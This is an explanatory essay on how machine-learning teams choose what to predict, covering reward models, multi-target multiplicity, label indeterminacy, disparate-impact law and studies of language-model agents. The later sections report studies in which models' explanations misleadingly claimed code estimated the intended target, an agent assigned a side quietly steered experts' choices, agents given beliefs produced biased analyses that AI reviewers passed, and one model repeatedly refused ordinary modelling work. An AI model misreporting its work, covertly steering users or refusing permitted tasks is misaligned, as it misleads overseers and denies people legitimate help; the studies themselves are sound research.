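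Mothilal and colleagues suggest recording each assumption as a premise that supports a stated conclusion, which they call its target (not to be confused with the variable a model predicts). They distinguish premises about what the conclusion means, whether the chosen action is appropriate, and whether it will achieve the goal. Their example comes from the technical report for Google's PaLM 2 model, which gives the answer "No" to a question about whether the developers had prioritised any group of annotators. If the goal was inclusive hiring, this answer presupposes a view of what inclusion means. It also presupposes that doing nothing was better than favouring an under-represented group, and that hiring stays inclusive without intervention.

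The same method separates three claims in the liver score. The goal is to give livers to those who benefit most.

- *Meaning:* benefit is survival within five years.
- *Appropriateness:* stopping at five years is better than relying on uncertain predictions about later ones.
- *Achievement:* ranking patients this way increases the years of life gained from transplants.

Patients and the public should have a say in the first claim. Statisticians can help with the second, and the third is an empirical claim that long-term records could refute. A list headed "assumptions" would have hidden these differences.

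The researchers did not test whether teams that use their framework find more assumptions or build better systems. The interviewees were also self-selected, since they had answered a call for people willing to talk about assumptions, and 18 of the 22 worked in the Global North. Their disagreements are still informative, because people who volunteer for such interviews have probably thought about the subject more than most of their colleagues.

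### Preferences as a stand-in for values

Developers of AI assistants rely on a premise that resembles an old one in economics. Alexandrova notes that economists have often treated the satisfaction of preferences, as shown by what people will pay, as the very definition of well-being. Many assistants learn from a similar kind of evidence. People compare two answers, A and B, and a *reward model* learns a number r for each answer so that

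P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If 60 per cent of raters prefer a blunt answer to a gentle one, the blunt answer's reward is higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. An assistant trained only to maximise reward would be blunt with everyone, including the 40 per cent who prefer a gentle answer. The formula also assumes that a single scale can rank any two answers, whatever the reasons for preferring one to the other.

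*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll et al., 2024) rejects the premise that preferences adequately represent human values. A rater may choose an answer because it is kind, true or short, and the comparison doesn't record the reason. People may also hold values that they can't weigh on one scale. The paper proposes that assistants follow standards suited to their role, such as those of a good tutor, and that the people affected negotiate these standards.

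One reply is that preferences at least come from the people concerned, whereas whoever writes a standard for tutors may impose a view that students have good reason to reject. This is the first of Alexandrova's dangers, and negotiation reduces it only if students take part. Another reply is to count only the preferences people would have if they were well informed and considered the long term. This would help with flattery, but "well informed" is an evaluative term, and somebody has to define it.

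Neither reply shows that being preferred makes an answer better. Comparisons are good evidence of what people like, and often of what they value. But a student working late at night may prefer a finished essay to an explanation, while her teacher, and perhaps the student herself later, would want the explanation. A developer who trains a model on the choice she made that night is choosing one preference over the other, and should write down which one and why.

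## Measuring how much the choice of target matters

A hospital that stops predicting total costs still has to choose between other targets, such as avoidable costs and the number of active chronic illnesses. Its staff may disagree about which is best, but the disagreement affects only patients who would be selected under one target and not another. A team can identify these patients before anyone settles the disagreement.

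Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, set out a way to do it. The team trains a model for each target it considers defensible, puts the predictions on a common scale, and combines them into an index:

index = α₁ŷ₁ + α₂ŷ₂ + … + α_Kŷ_K.

Each ŷ is the prediction for one target, and the weights α are non-negative and add up to 1. If there are k places, the k people with the highest index get them. Giving one target a weight of 1 is the same as using that target alone. The team then varies the weights and checks who gains or loses a place.

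Some agencies already combine predictions like this. Allegheny County's tool for allocating housing to homeless people adds up three predictions: inpatient mental health care, a jail booking, and four or more emergency visits within a year. Adding them without weights treats all three as equally important, a choice people could dispute.

### Four patients and two places

Suppose a hospital has two places and four patients, each with a score for predicted cost and a score for predicted illness. Let w be the weight on illness and 1 − w the weight on cost.

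| Patient | Cost | Illness | Index | Best rank | Worst rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 9 − 5w | 1 | 3 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 7 − w | 1 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 9 | 3 + 6w | 1 | 3 |
| D | 2 | 3 | 2 + w | 4 | 4 |

Selecting on cost alone picks A and B, and selecting on illness alone picks B and C. B is selected at every weighting and D never is, so the weighting affects the outcome for half the patients, A and C. They tie when 9 − 5w = 3 + 6w, where w is the weight on illness, which gives w = 6/11, or about 0.55. A gets the remaining place below that weight, and C gets it above.

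Watson-Daniels and colleagues call A and C *flippable points*, because they are selected at some weights but not at others. B and D are *stable points*, whose result is the same at every weight. *Top-k ambiguity* is the share of people who are flippable, which is 50 per cent in this example.

This greatly narrows the dispute about weights. A has 6 more points than C for cost, and C has 5 more than A for illness, so C should get the place if a point of illness counts for more than 1.2 points of cost. Doctors and patients who agree that illness should make up at least 60 per cent of the index would therefore both choose C, even if they prefer different weights.

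The number of places matters as well.

| Places | Flippable | Always selected | Top-k ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | Nobody | 75% |
| 2 | A, C | B | 50% |
| 3 | Nobody | A, B, C | 0% |

With a single place, B is selected only when w is between 1/2 and 4/7. Cost alone would select A and illness alone would select C, so a team that compared only those two models would not learn that B could be selected. Trying weights in steps of 0.1 would also miss this range, apart from a tie between A and B at 0.5.

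### Searching every weight

Watson-Daniels and colleagues cover all the weights with an *integer program*, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. They run it for one person at a time. Every other person has a variable that equals 1 if their index is higher than this person's and 0 if it is lower, so the variables add up to the number of people ahead. Choosing the weights to minimise this sum gives the person's best rank, and choosing them to maximise it gives the worst. The person is flippable if the best rank earns a place and the worst doesn't.

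Solving this for thousands of patients takes time, so it helps to rule some out first. If at least k people each score higher than someone on every target, that person can never be selected. D scores lower than A, B and C on both cost and illness, so a team can rule D out without solving a program. Watson-Daniels and colleagues give a more complicated test for this step, but it never excludes anyone because it requires a certain bound to be negative, which is impossible. With only two targets, a team can also calculate the weight at which each pair of people ties and check one weight in each interval between ties.

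The choice of common scale affects the results. Doubling every illness score would move the tie between A and C from 6/11 to 3/8, but the same patients would still be flippable. Converting scores to ranks or percentiles can change who is flippable. If each target is ranked from 4 for the highest score to 1 for the lowest, B's index is 3 at every weight, and A or C has a higher index except at w = 1/2, where all three tie. B can then no longer win outright when there is only one place. A team should therefore report the scale along with the weights.

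### Results on the health data

Watson-Daniels and colleagues tried the method on data that Obermeyer's team released after its study of the care-management software. The team generated these semi-synthetic data to resemble patient records that were too sensitive to publish. The data can show how the method works, but they are weaker evidence than real records of how many patients the choice of target affects.

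The researchers first used linear models to repeat the earlier comparison of three targets (total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic illnesses), and got similar results. For each model, they looked at the 3 per cent of patients with the highest scores. The share of each outcome that these patients accounted for differed by less than 5 percentage points between models, but the share who were Black differed by more than 10 points.

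A second integer program, set up to select the most Black patients, put 5 per cent of the weight on total costs, 95 per cent on illness and none on avoidable costs. The researchers chose the weights on one set of patients and tested them on another, where the index still captured each outcome reasonably well. They call this a potential "best of both worlds" solution. But an index that is 95 per cent illness is nearly the same as a model of illness alone, so most of the change probably came from replacing the target rather than from mixing targets.

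Mixing mattered more in an artificial example, where most members of a protected group were middle-aged. One target favoured the young and the other could favour the old. Neither model ranked middle-aged people first, but a combination of the two did. Similarly, B could win the single place only when both targets counted.

The researchers also compared the effect of changing targets with the effect of changing models. For any one target, many models usually fit the data almost equally well but select different people. This is called *model multiplicity*, and the set of near-best models is called the *Rashomon set*. Among near-best linear models, ambiguity levelled off at just over 1 per cent for illness and slightly over 2 per cent for total costs, compared with nearly 5 per cent across the three targets.

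By the formulas that Watson-Daniels and colleagues cite, the single-target figures are shares of the people selected, while the figure across targets is a share of everyone, so they are not directly comparable. The racial make-up of the selected group allows a rough check. If the Black share rises by 10 percentage points, at least 10 per cent of the places must have gone to different people, compared with about 2 per cent for near-best models of total costs. The two analyses used different features, but the finding that the target matters more than the model looks sound for these data.

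Early choices other than the target can also matter a lot. *Data as a Lever* (2025) reports that changing how missing values are filled in could raise the share of people with conflicting predictions from 14 to 24 per cent.

When the hospital had places for 10 per cent of patients, more than half of those selected were the same whatever weights were used.

### Why a stable refusal can still be wrong

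D never gets a place but may still be ill. A patient who rarely sees a doctor will have low costs and few recorded illnesses, however ill they are. The method compares only targets that someone has listed and measured. Guerdan and colleagues found that data scientists tend to build targets from whatever data they have, so the listed targets may all miss the same people. If the hospital screened all four patients and found that D was the sickest, the screening result would be a third target, and D would become flippable.

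*RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating health-care AI before use, recommends that a measure of need used to check fairness should be independent of the outcome the model learned to predict, make sense to a clinician, and come from outside the model's own data. If the fairness verdict changes from one measure to another, the framework recommends obtaining an independent measure of need, but it does not treat the change as an automatic reason to stop deployment.

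A bad target causes the opposite problem by making people look flippable when there is little doubt about them. A's claim to a place depends on the cost score. If the hospital accepts that cost is a poor measure of need, it should remove cost from the list, and C then gets the place.

*Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason not to trust stable refusals. The study used the same released data to simulate a hospital with places for 250 of 1,000 patients. About 320 qualified, because they would have at least two chronic illnesses in the coming year. The study sampled near-best models in four ways and, depending on the method, between 10 and 30 per cent of the qualified patients were never selected by any model. A typical single selection left out about 32 per cent of them, so with the method that produced the 30 per cent figure, nearly all the qualified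 patients left out of one selection were left out of every one.

Jain and colleagues compare these selections with all the others that would have included as many qualified patients. Even small groups have many such alternatives. If six of ten people qualify and there are five places, there are 15 × 4 = 60 ways to choose four qualified people and one unqualified person. But a hospital can identify these selections only with hindsight, so the comparison shows that models leave some people out and doesn't show how to find them.

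One of their suggestions is a partial lottery, in which the highest-scoring patients receive three quarters of the places and a weighted draw among the next patients in line fills the rest. In the simulations, this lowered the share of places that went to qualified patients by only about one percentage point. In the four-patient case, B would get a place and A and C would draw lots for the other. The lottery is fair if the hospital has no better reason to rely on illness than on cost. If it has such a reason, the lottery gives A a chance at C's expense.

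Ambiguity can also exaggerate the problem, because it counts a person as flippable even when very few weights change the result. With one place, B wins in only 7 per cent of the range of w, but counts as much as A and C. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) similarly argues that many good models may exist for predicting reoffending, but if their predictions mostly overlap, they disagree far less than a worst-case analysis suggests. A team should therefore report how many people are flippable and the range of weights that would select each of them.

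*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) argues that the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to give information about the systems' performance for specific people, and that measuring conflicting predictions is a suitable way to comply.

### When the true outcome is unknowable

A team can agree on what to predict and still have to choose between several versions of the target. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer, 2025) studied models that predict whether a patient in a coma after a cardiac arrest will recover. Of 2,676 patients at one American hospital, 1,650 died after doctors withdrew life support, so nobody can know whether they would have recovered.

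The researchers trained ten models and handled these patients differently in each. In one they excluded the patients, in another they assumed that the doctors had always been right, and in a third they gave each patient the outcome of the most similar patient whose life support had continued. For several models they used estimates from a panel of 38 experts, for example by averaging them or taking the most optimistic.

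All ten models did about equally well on patients with known outcomes, ranking a patient who recovered above one who didn't 92 to 93 per cent of the time. Their predictions differed sharply for patients with unknown outcomes. If doctors withdrew life support whenever the predicted chance of recovery was 1 per cent or less, they would withdraw it from 52 per cent of these patients using the model built on the assumption that past doctors were right, and from 0.6 per cent using the model based on the most hopeful expert's judgement. For 323 of the 1,650 patients, nearly a fifth, at least one model predicted a chance of 1 per cent or less while another predicted more than 10 per cent.

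Some of this disagreement comes from weak methods. For 202 of the 323 patients, the model that relied on the doctors' judgement gave a chance of 1 per cent or less, while the model that copied outcomes from similar patients gave more than 10 per cent. Schoeffer and colleagues themselves doubt the assumptions behind both methods. A team with good reason to reject one of them might find fewer conflicts, but it could not use the known outcomes to choose, because all ten models fit them equally well.

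Schoeffer and colleagues recommend that developers report how they filled in the unknown outcomes, why they chose that method, what it assumes, and how the results differ under any other methods they considered. They also suggest predicting something knowable instead, such as how experts judged similar cases. A doctor would learn less from such a prediction about whether the patient will wake up, but would not be given a guess presented as a fact.

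### Choosing weights to change group shares

The same program can find the weights that select the most Black patients and the weights that select the fewest. Neither result shows which weights are right, and people disagree about whether each group's share of the selected patients should influence the choice at all.

*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) draws on the American doctrine of *disparate impact*, under which a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. A company can defend the practice by arguing that it is necessary. The paper argues that a model is hardly necessary if another works as well and disadvantages the group less, so companies should have to make a reasonable search for one. Its main example is the lender Upstart, whose model approved Black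 applicants less often than White ones. An independent monitor tried different subsets of the model's inputs and found versions with a smaller gap in approval rates and comparable performance. Since such a search could continue indefinitely, *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) proposes a rule for stopping once further models are unlikely to reduce the gap by enough to matter.

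This argument works less well for a choice between targets. Two models of loan default can be equally accurate, but a model of cost and a model of illness predict different things, so equal accuracy wouldn't show that they serve the hospital equally well. The team first has to argue that each target suits its purpose.

The US government has moved the other way. In August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission stopped bringing disparate-impact cases, saying that they exceed its authority and effectively require companies to make decisions based on race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, reports that other federal agencies had already taken the same position. The health department has dropped the doctrine from its rules under Title VI, the law against racial discrimination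 in federally funded programmes, as KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) explains. These changes limit what the agencies enforce but don't repeal the doctrine where Congress has written it into law, as it did for employment in 1991.

The commission's objection has some merit here. An index can give two patients with identical records the same score, whatever their race, even though whoever set its weights did so by looking at race. In the artificial example, the weights favoured middle-aged people only because the protected group was mostly middle-aged. Nobody had shown that middle-aged people needed more help. A 70-year-old who lost a place for that reason would have a fair complaint.

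The health data are different because cost understated the needs of Black patients, which was a separate reason to give illness more weight. This would have justified the change even if nobody had counted how many Black patients each model selected. Coston similarly holds that when a model may be predicting the wrong thing, its developers should return to the problem formulation rather than follow the usual practice of penalising gaps between groups during training.

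It therefore seems best for a team to decide which targets and weights it can defend before it looks at group shares. It can then legitimately choose the defensible weights that most reduce a disparity, as long as it discloses that it did so. The team should check the result on new patients, since Jain and colleagues cite research in which models that looked less discriminatory during development became more discriminatory in use. It should also publish the lowest and highest group shares that the defensible weights allow. A patients' group could then see whether the hospital's weights produce shares near either end of that range and ask why.

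## When a language model formulates the problem

CarCorp's staff argued for months about what to predict, and a researcher could write the arguments down. An analyst can now describe a goal to an AI *agent* and have a trained model within the hour. An agent is a program in which a language model writes code, runs it and acts on the results. If the analyst hasn't said exactly what to predict and from which records, the agent has to decide.

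A decision about how to formulate the problem may take up one line of code. For a child-welfare hotline, it could be the filter that keeps only the calls nobody investigated. Without it, the predictive model learns the risk under past decisions instead of the risk if the county does nothing. An agent may get this wrong. It may also make a defensible choice on a matter that someone else should have decided, and the analyst may not notice.

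### A test with 9,240 responses

In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) tested how well language models handle decision dependency, where past decisions have affected the outcomes in the data. They asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write prediction code for child welfare, health care and job training. Each request described the task, explained the columns and showed ten rows of data. The correct target was always the outcome without the intervention: another child welfare call if nobody investigates, a patient's costs outside a care programme, or a jobseeker's earnings without training.

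The request had seven versions. The barest gave only the general setting. Three explained in everyday language how the intervention affects outcomes and when staff would use the predictions, and two of those also stated the target. The fifth gave the target in mathematical notation and told the model to assume conditional ignorability. The sixth told it to train only on people who had not received the intervention, and the seventh combined the target, the assumption and the procedure. Each model answered every version 30 times for each of four datasets, two of which were forms of the child-welfare data. This produced 840 responses per model and 9,240 in all.

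Code counted as correct if it used one of three methods. The first trains only on people the agency did not help. The second does the same but gives more weight to those the agency would usually have helped. The third trains on everyone, with the agency's decision as a feature, and sets that feature to "no" when predicting. The table shows the percentage of responses with correct code. Zhang and Coston tested the six older models in August 2026 and the five newer ones in September.

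| What the request contained | Models | Child welfare | Health care | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General setting only | Older | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| General setting only | Newer | 23 | 2 | 78 |
| Plain description of how decisions affect outcomes | Older | 51 | 57 | 51 |
| Plain description of how decisions affect outcomes | Newer | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Target, assumption and procedure | Older | 99 | 100 | 99 |
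| Target, assumption and procedure | Newer | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Performance varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. The newer models gave 34 correct child-welfare responses without guidance, of which Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 24 and Claude Fable 5.1 wrote 7. The other three newer models together gave 3 correct responses out of 90, so a team can't assume that a recent model will respond correctly.

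The employment result probably overstates the models' ability. Its data come from a job-training study that is famous in causal inference research, and Zhang and Coston suspect that the models were trained on this literature. The models would not have that advantage with an agency's own records.

The mistake may have mattered least in the health-care case, even though that result looks the worst. Records understate what costs would have been without the programme by the share of patients enrolled times the average saving per enrolled patient, and only about 0.9 per cent of these patients were enrolled. If the programme saved $5,000 per enrolled patient, the average error across all patients would be $45. The error could be much larger for the sickest patients, who are more likely to be enrolled. At the child-welfare hotline, where workers investigated about half of the calls, the same mistake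 could seriously distort the scores. Zhang and Coston judged whether the method was right but did not assess how far a wrong method would shift the predictions.

### Naming the problem without fixing it

Most of the child-welfare failures occurred even though the response described the problem. Of the newer models' 150 unguided responses, 34 fixed the problem, 86 (57 per cent) described it in the explanation but still trained on all the calls, and 30 did neither. In health care, 3 fixed it, 60 named it without fixing it, and 87 did neither.

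In 63 of the 86 child-welfare cases, the model's explanation included a warning that the code did not estimate the risk without intervention. This helps an analyst who reads the warning and knows what to do about it. But a county installs the code without the explanation, so the call worker who later sees a high score won't see the warning.

It's worse when the explanation describes the right target but the code doesn't estimate it. One response claimed that its model could rank families by their risk if no one investigated, although the code had trained it on investigated families too. Zhang and Coston class a response as misleading if it claims to estimate the intended target and either its code doesn't do so or it misdescribes the code. Among the older models, 3.8 per cent of unguided responses and 8.1 per cent of responses to the plain-language requests were misleading. The rate may have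 been higher for the plain-language requests because they gave the models a description of the target to repeat. The newer models made misleading claims in only 2 of 1,350 responses to those requests.

Even correct code gives the right answer only under certain assumptions, and the models rarely stated them. When asked to train on people left alone, the older models named a necessary assumption in 2.4 per cent of their correct responses and the newer ones in 21.1 per cent. The newer models' rate was higher in child welfare, at 36 per cent, but Claude Opus 5.5 supplied 29 of the 54 responses that named an assumption there. An analyst could easily get working code with no reminder that call workers may have acted on something the form doesn't record, such as fear in a caller's voice.

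### Writing the causal model into the request

The most useful result is that plain language was enough for the newer models. The simplest of the plain-language requests never stated the target. It explained that the intervention affects the outcome, and when staff would use the predictions. The newer models then wrote correct code in 448 of 450 responses. They evidently knew the statistical method already, and needed to be told about one arrow:

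investigation → another call

A team that has written the causal part of its problem statement can paste it into the request. The county's might read:

> The workers who take calls decide whether to investigate each one. An investigation can lead to services that make another call less likely. Workers will see the score before they decide. Predict the chance of another call within six months if nobody investigates, and train only on calls that nobody investigated. List what must be true for this to work, and the facts that workers knew but our columns don't include.

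The last sentence is included because the models seldom stated their assumptions without being asked. Zhang and Coston recommend that analysts state the assumptions themselves and give the target both in words and in notation, here E[Y | X, T = 0]. Analysts should also specify in the request which column holds the outcome, which holds the decision, and which facts were known beforehand. They should then read the code itself to check which columns and rows it uses and any weights it applies. Nobody has yet tested whether this advice helps working analysts.

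Only someone who already knows that investigations change later calls can write such a request, and a team that doesn't know this will send something closer to the barest version. Such a team could first ask a model how past decisions might have changed the outcomes in the data, and request code only after discussing the answer with staff. A model would probably raise the issue when asked about child welfare, since newer models mentioned it unprompted in 80 per cent of those responses, but they did so in only 42 per cent of the health-care responses.

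A model can also follow a precise request and build a bad target. The health-care test counted a patient's expected cost without the programme as the correct answer, and the newer models produced code for it every time when given full instructions. But cost is the proxy that understated the needs of Black patients. Zhang and Coston say that correcting for past decisions does not fix this, and they did not test whether models would object to cost as a measure of need. They chose decision dependency partly because it has a definite remedy in code. It would be rash to expect similar success rates with bad proxies, which have no such remedy.

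The older language models refused outright to build the child-welfare model 44 times, and 43 of those refusals came from a single OpenAI model. The success rates exclude these refusals.

Claude Opus 4.8, one of the older models tested, scored the responses, and one of the researchers scored 423 of them by hand as a check. In the main check on the newer models, Claude and the researcher agreed about the code in 104 of 105 cases, so scoring errors can't explain the large differences in the table. They agreed less well on some measures of the explanations.

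The data are a bigger reason for caution. The child-welfare and health-care records were synthetic, and the health-care and employment data were public. Some responses named the source even though Zhang and Coston had renamed the columns and altered the numbers. The models also answered a single request without running any code. An agent that can explore the data and ask questions might do better, or it might just give the analyst more code to check.

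### Experts who followed a coin flip

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports a randomised trial that tested this assumption with 50 people experienced in causal inference. Each used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to advise a fictional farming cooperative on whether to expand or end an advisory service for farms. The cooperative's board wanted productivity to rise by about 3 to 4 per cent, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026).

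*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes four decisions the analysts faced. They could measure productivity by crop yield per hectare or by yield per unit of operating cost. They could compare how farms changed over time or adjust for differences in their levels. They could estimate the effect for the enrolled farms or for the full membership, and they could count every farm equally or weight farms by production. For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent made an honest case for that option, and the analysts didn't know it had been assigned a side.

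They chose the agent's side 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Zhang and Coston report 92 per cent for the outcome measure alone.

Choosing an outcome measure is a judgement about what the board should care about. Suppose the advisers persuade farms to use more fertiliser, which raises yield per hectare by 6 per cent and operating costs by 5 per cent. Yield per unit of cost then rises by only about 1 per cent (1.06 / 1.05). The service passes the board's test on yield per hectare but fails it on yield per unit of cost. A farmer with little land might prefer the first measure, and a farmer with little cash the second. In the trial, a coin toss largely determined which measure was chosen.

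In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips alone were enough to predict 82 per cent of the recommendations to expand or end the service correctly. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 per cent of the time. The agent was also randomly assigned a view on the recommendation itself, but the direct effect of that view was smaller, at 17 percentage points, and not statistically significant (p = 0.069). Most of the influence apparently came through the earlier choices.

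When the analysts later explained their decisions, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. A team that writes its problem statement after the work is done may therefore sincerely record reasons it acquired from the agent, and a reader would have no way to tell where they came from.

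The analysts' decisions weren't necessarily bad, since both options were defensible and some people may have followed the agent because its argument was good. The setting was also unusual because the agent was instructed to take a side. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) lists further limits: the study used one task and synthetic data, and the analysts were new to farming. But the analysts seldom looked for the other side of the argument. In 39 per cent of decisions, they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

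An agent without instructions still tends towards certain options. When the researchers ran one this way, it chose the same five options in 91 per cent of runs. If many organisations use the same agent, they could all reach the same answer because of these default tendencies, and their agreement would look like independent confirmation.

One argument for accepting some of this influence is that AI may reduce errors. IT之家 reports serious flaws in 55 per cent of the analyses done without AI and 6 per cent of those done with it, with median times of 90 and 65 minutes respectively. However, *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (新智元, 2026) says that the group without AI had only 11 people, who had chosen to work that way. The percentages therefore represent about 6 flawed analyses out of 11 without AI and 3 out of 50 with it, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

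*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026) found a less favourable pattern among 20 professionals who all used the same agent for a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often divided up the task and checked the agent's output, and they completed less of the test. Because participants chose how much to delegate, this study can't show that delegation caused the invalid solutions either.

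KIberblick suggests that analysts write down which way they lean before they consult the agent. That would leave a record, but it may not stop the agent from swaying their decision. In the trial, 60 per cent of analysts who had already taken a view switched when the agent disagreed. Herdağdelen and colleagues propose that agents give the best case for every option or ask for the user's view first. It seems safer for the team to choose the target variable with affected people before anyone opens the agent. The agent can then write the code, which Zhang and Coston's test suggests it does reliably once the target is explicit.

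### Opposite conclusions from the same data

An analyst can also steer an agent, deliberately or not. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents opposing beliefs on four disputed questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. They stated the belief in a short paragraph and also told every agent to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and reported one. With 20 agents for each belief on each question, the study produced 160 reports.

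On all four questions, agents with opposing beliefs reported systematically different results. In an earlier project, 42 teams of human researchers analysed the same immigration data, and the estimates of teams for and against immigration differed by 0.028 on average. The agents' estimates differed by 0.020, or 72 per cent of the human gap. After the data were scrambled to remove any real link between immigration and attitudes, a gap of 0.008 remained, so the agents' choices can create a difference even when no link exists.

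In the logs, agents with opposite beliefs got nearly identical results in the first round. An anti-immigration agent and a pro-immigration agent then saw much the same slightly negative estimate. The first took it as evidence that immigration lowers support, while the second attributed it to differences between countries and adjusted for them. Their later models diverged, and at the end each agent tended to report a result that suited its belief.

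Review did little to expose this. An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 reports (86 per cent). In a sample of 40, at least two of the three human reviewers passed 31 (78 per cent). They saw a summary like the one in a published paper, which did not mention the other 99 models. Each analysis took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, so a company that wants a favourable finding could run 100 analyses for about $168 and publish only one.

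Stating the estimand in advance doesn't remove this freedom. Miao and colleagues found similar gaps when every agent had to estimate the same quantity. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, also fixed the estimand for each of their three datasets, then ran four language models a total of 4,946 times. An AI auditor approved 3,303 of the runs. On a question about television news and political views, some approved runs found a positive effect and others a negative one. These runs differed in choices such as which other variables they adjusted for and which survey years they combined.

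Bertran and colleagues also varied what they told the agents about the hypothesis. The share of runs that supported it differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the most sceptical and the most eager instructions, depending on the dataset. The eager instructions explicitly encouraged *p-hacking*, which means trying analyses until one gives the desired result. The auditor rejected 57 per cent of the runs with those instructions, compared with 21 per cent of those with the sceptical ones. Agents told only that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible differed much less.

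*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (Alizadeh et al., 2026) found no statistically clear effect of a biased prompt on either Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, but with 20 runs per condition, the study could easily have missed one. So a stated belief can sometimes bias an analysis, but not reliably, and open encouragement to search for a result has a much larger effect. A team should keep a record of how it words its requests, since "show that our score finds the sickest patients" may not get the same analysis as "check whether it does".

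### Using many agents to find alternatives

Agents can run many analyses with little effort, which can also help a team see how much its result depends on its choices. Miao and colleagues propose the *m-value*, the probability that a plausible analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. Agents estimate it by carrying out many analyses and logging them all. If 3 in 100 give an effect at least as large as the published one, the m-value is 0.03. Of the human teams' immigration results, 13.5 per cent had an m-value below 0.05, compared with about 5 per cent expected if the teams had picked at random from the same range of analyses.

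A development team could similarly give several dozen agents the practical goal and a description of the data, ask each to propose and defend a target, and collect the distinct proposals. It could then compare whom each defensible target would select, as Watson-Daniels and colleagues did with the hospital's targets.

However, running the same agent repeatedly won't produce many distinct proposals. If it makes the same choices in 91 per cent of runs, as the agent in Anthropic's trial did, about two runs in 20 will differ. The team would do better to use models from several developers and tell each agent to defend a different target or argue for a particular party, such as a patient or a call worker. As with models that list stakeholders, the people concerned still have to say whether the arguments reflect their views.

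Agreement among agents is not evidence that a formulation is right. In Zhang and Coston's health-care test, 147 of the 150 unguided responses from the newer models failed to correct for past decisions, so a majority vote would have produced the same mistake. An m-value measures how unusual a result is, not whether it is true, so it could count against a correct analysis that hardly any other agent had produced. The team therefore has to read the rare proposals as carefully as the common ones.

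All the agents also work from the records they are given. They could propose many targets from a hospital's insurance claims, and every one might still miss patients who are ill but never see a doctor.

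## Writing the assumptions down and opening them to challenge

A team that chooses its target variable before anyone uses an AI agent still needs to record that choice. The hospital's entry on diagnosed illness and the county's entry on repeat calls each covered one part of a problem statement. The table below is a template for the whole statement, filled in for an invented hospital choosing patients for a care-management programme.

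| Field | What to write | The hospital's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The practical result, in words a patient would use | Give nurse support to the patients who are most ill |
| Target and rejected alternatives | The recorded quantity, and why each other candidate lost | Number of active chronic conditions next year. Not total cost, because equally ill patients cost less if they struggle to get care. Not avoidable costs, because they miss illness that never leads to a hospital visit. |
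| Causal claims | Each belief, with the evidence that would refute it | Doctors record at least 70 per cent of the illness of patients with poor access to care. A free screening of a random sample could refute this. |
| Affected parties | Each role, and who speaks for it | Patients offered a place, patients refused one, nurses, and people who rarely see a doctor, for whom a local clinic speaks |
| Value judgements | Each judgement, with the strongest objection to it | Every chronic condition counts the same. Objection: one agonising illness can be worse than two mild ones. |
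| Decision-maker | A named person who can change the target | The medical director, who answers objections within 30 days |
| Triggers for revision | Events that reopen the statement | A new target, data source or cutoff; the screening results; five objections that give the same reason |

People can contest a problem statement only if it contains something definite to dispute. "The model uses clinically appropriate data" is too vague for that. The entry on causal claims is specific enough, because a clinic nurse may know that her patients' records are far emptier than the team assumed there. The rejected alternatives also help, since someone who dislikes the target can argue for another one and see the team's objections to it.

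The evidence used to test a claim must also be strong enough to refute it. Suppose the screening finds 50 chronic conditions among patients with poor access, and their records already contain 40 of them. The recorded share is 80 per cent with a margin of error of 11 percentage points, so the true share could be just under 70 per cent. If the records contain 160 out of 200 conditions, the margin is about 5.5 points and the result supports the claim. Both margins treat the conditions as independent, which understates the uncertainty when one patient has several. The team should choose the sample size when it writes the claim, because otherwise it could call any disappointing result inconclusive.

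Someone who holds the strongest objection should write it, because a team that writes its own objection tends to choose one it can answer. If nobody outside the team has commented yet, the team should record that in the field.

### Three published tools

Enni and Assent (2021), in *Learning by Design*, propose eight questions that developers answer in writing as they build a model:

1. What should the model achieve?
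2. What are good examples of the desired behaviour?
3. Which features of those examples are relevant, and which are not?
4. What kinds of pattern should the model use, and how complex are they?
5. How will the developers compare competing models?
6. How will they search for the best one?
7. How should the output be presented?
8. How will they evaluate performance where people actually use the model?

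The second question is the most useful for problem formulation. To answer it, a team that trains on medical bills would have to write that the hospital's past spending is an example of desired behaviour, and somebody might then object. The fourth question gives later researchers an expectation to test. For example, Enni and Assent mention that developers assumed certain image classifiers recognised objects by building up shapes, until experiments showed how much the classifiers relied on texture.

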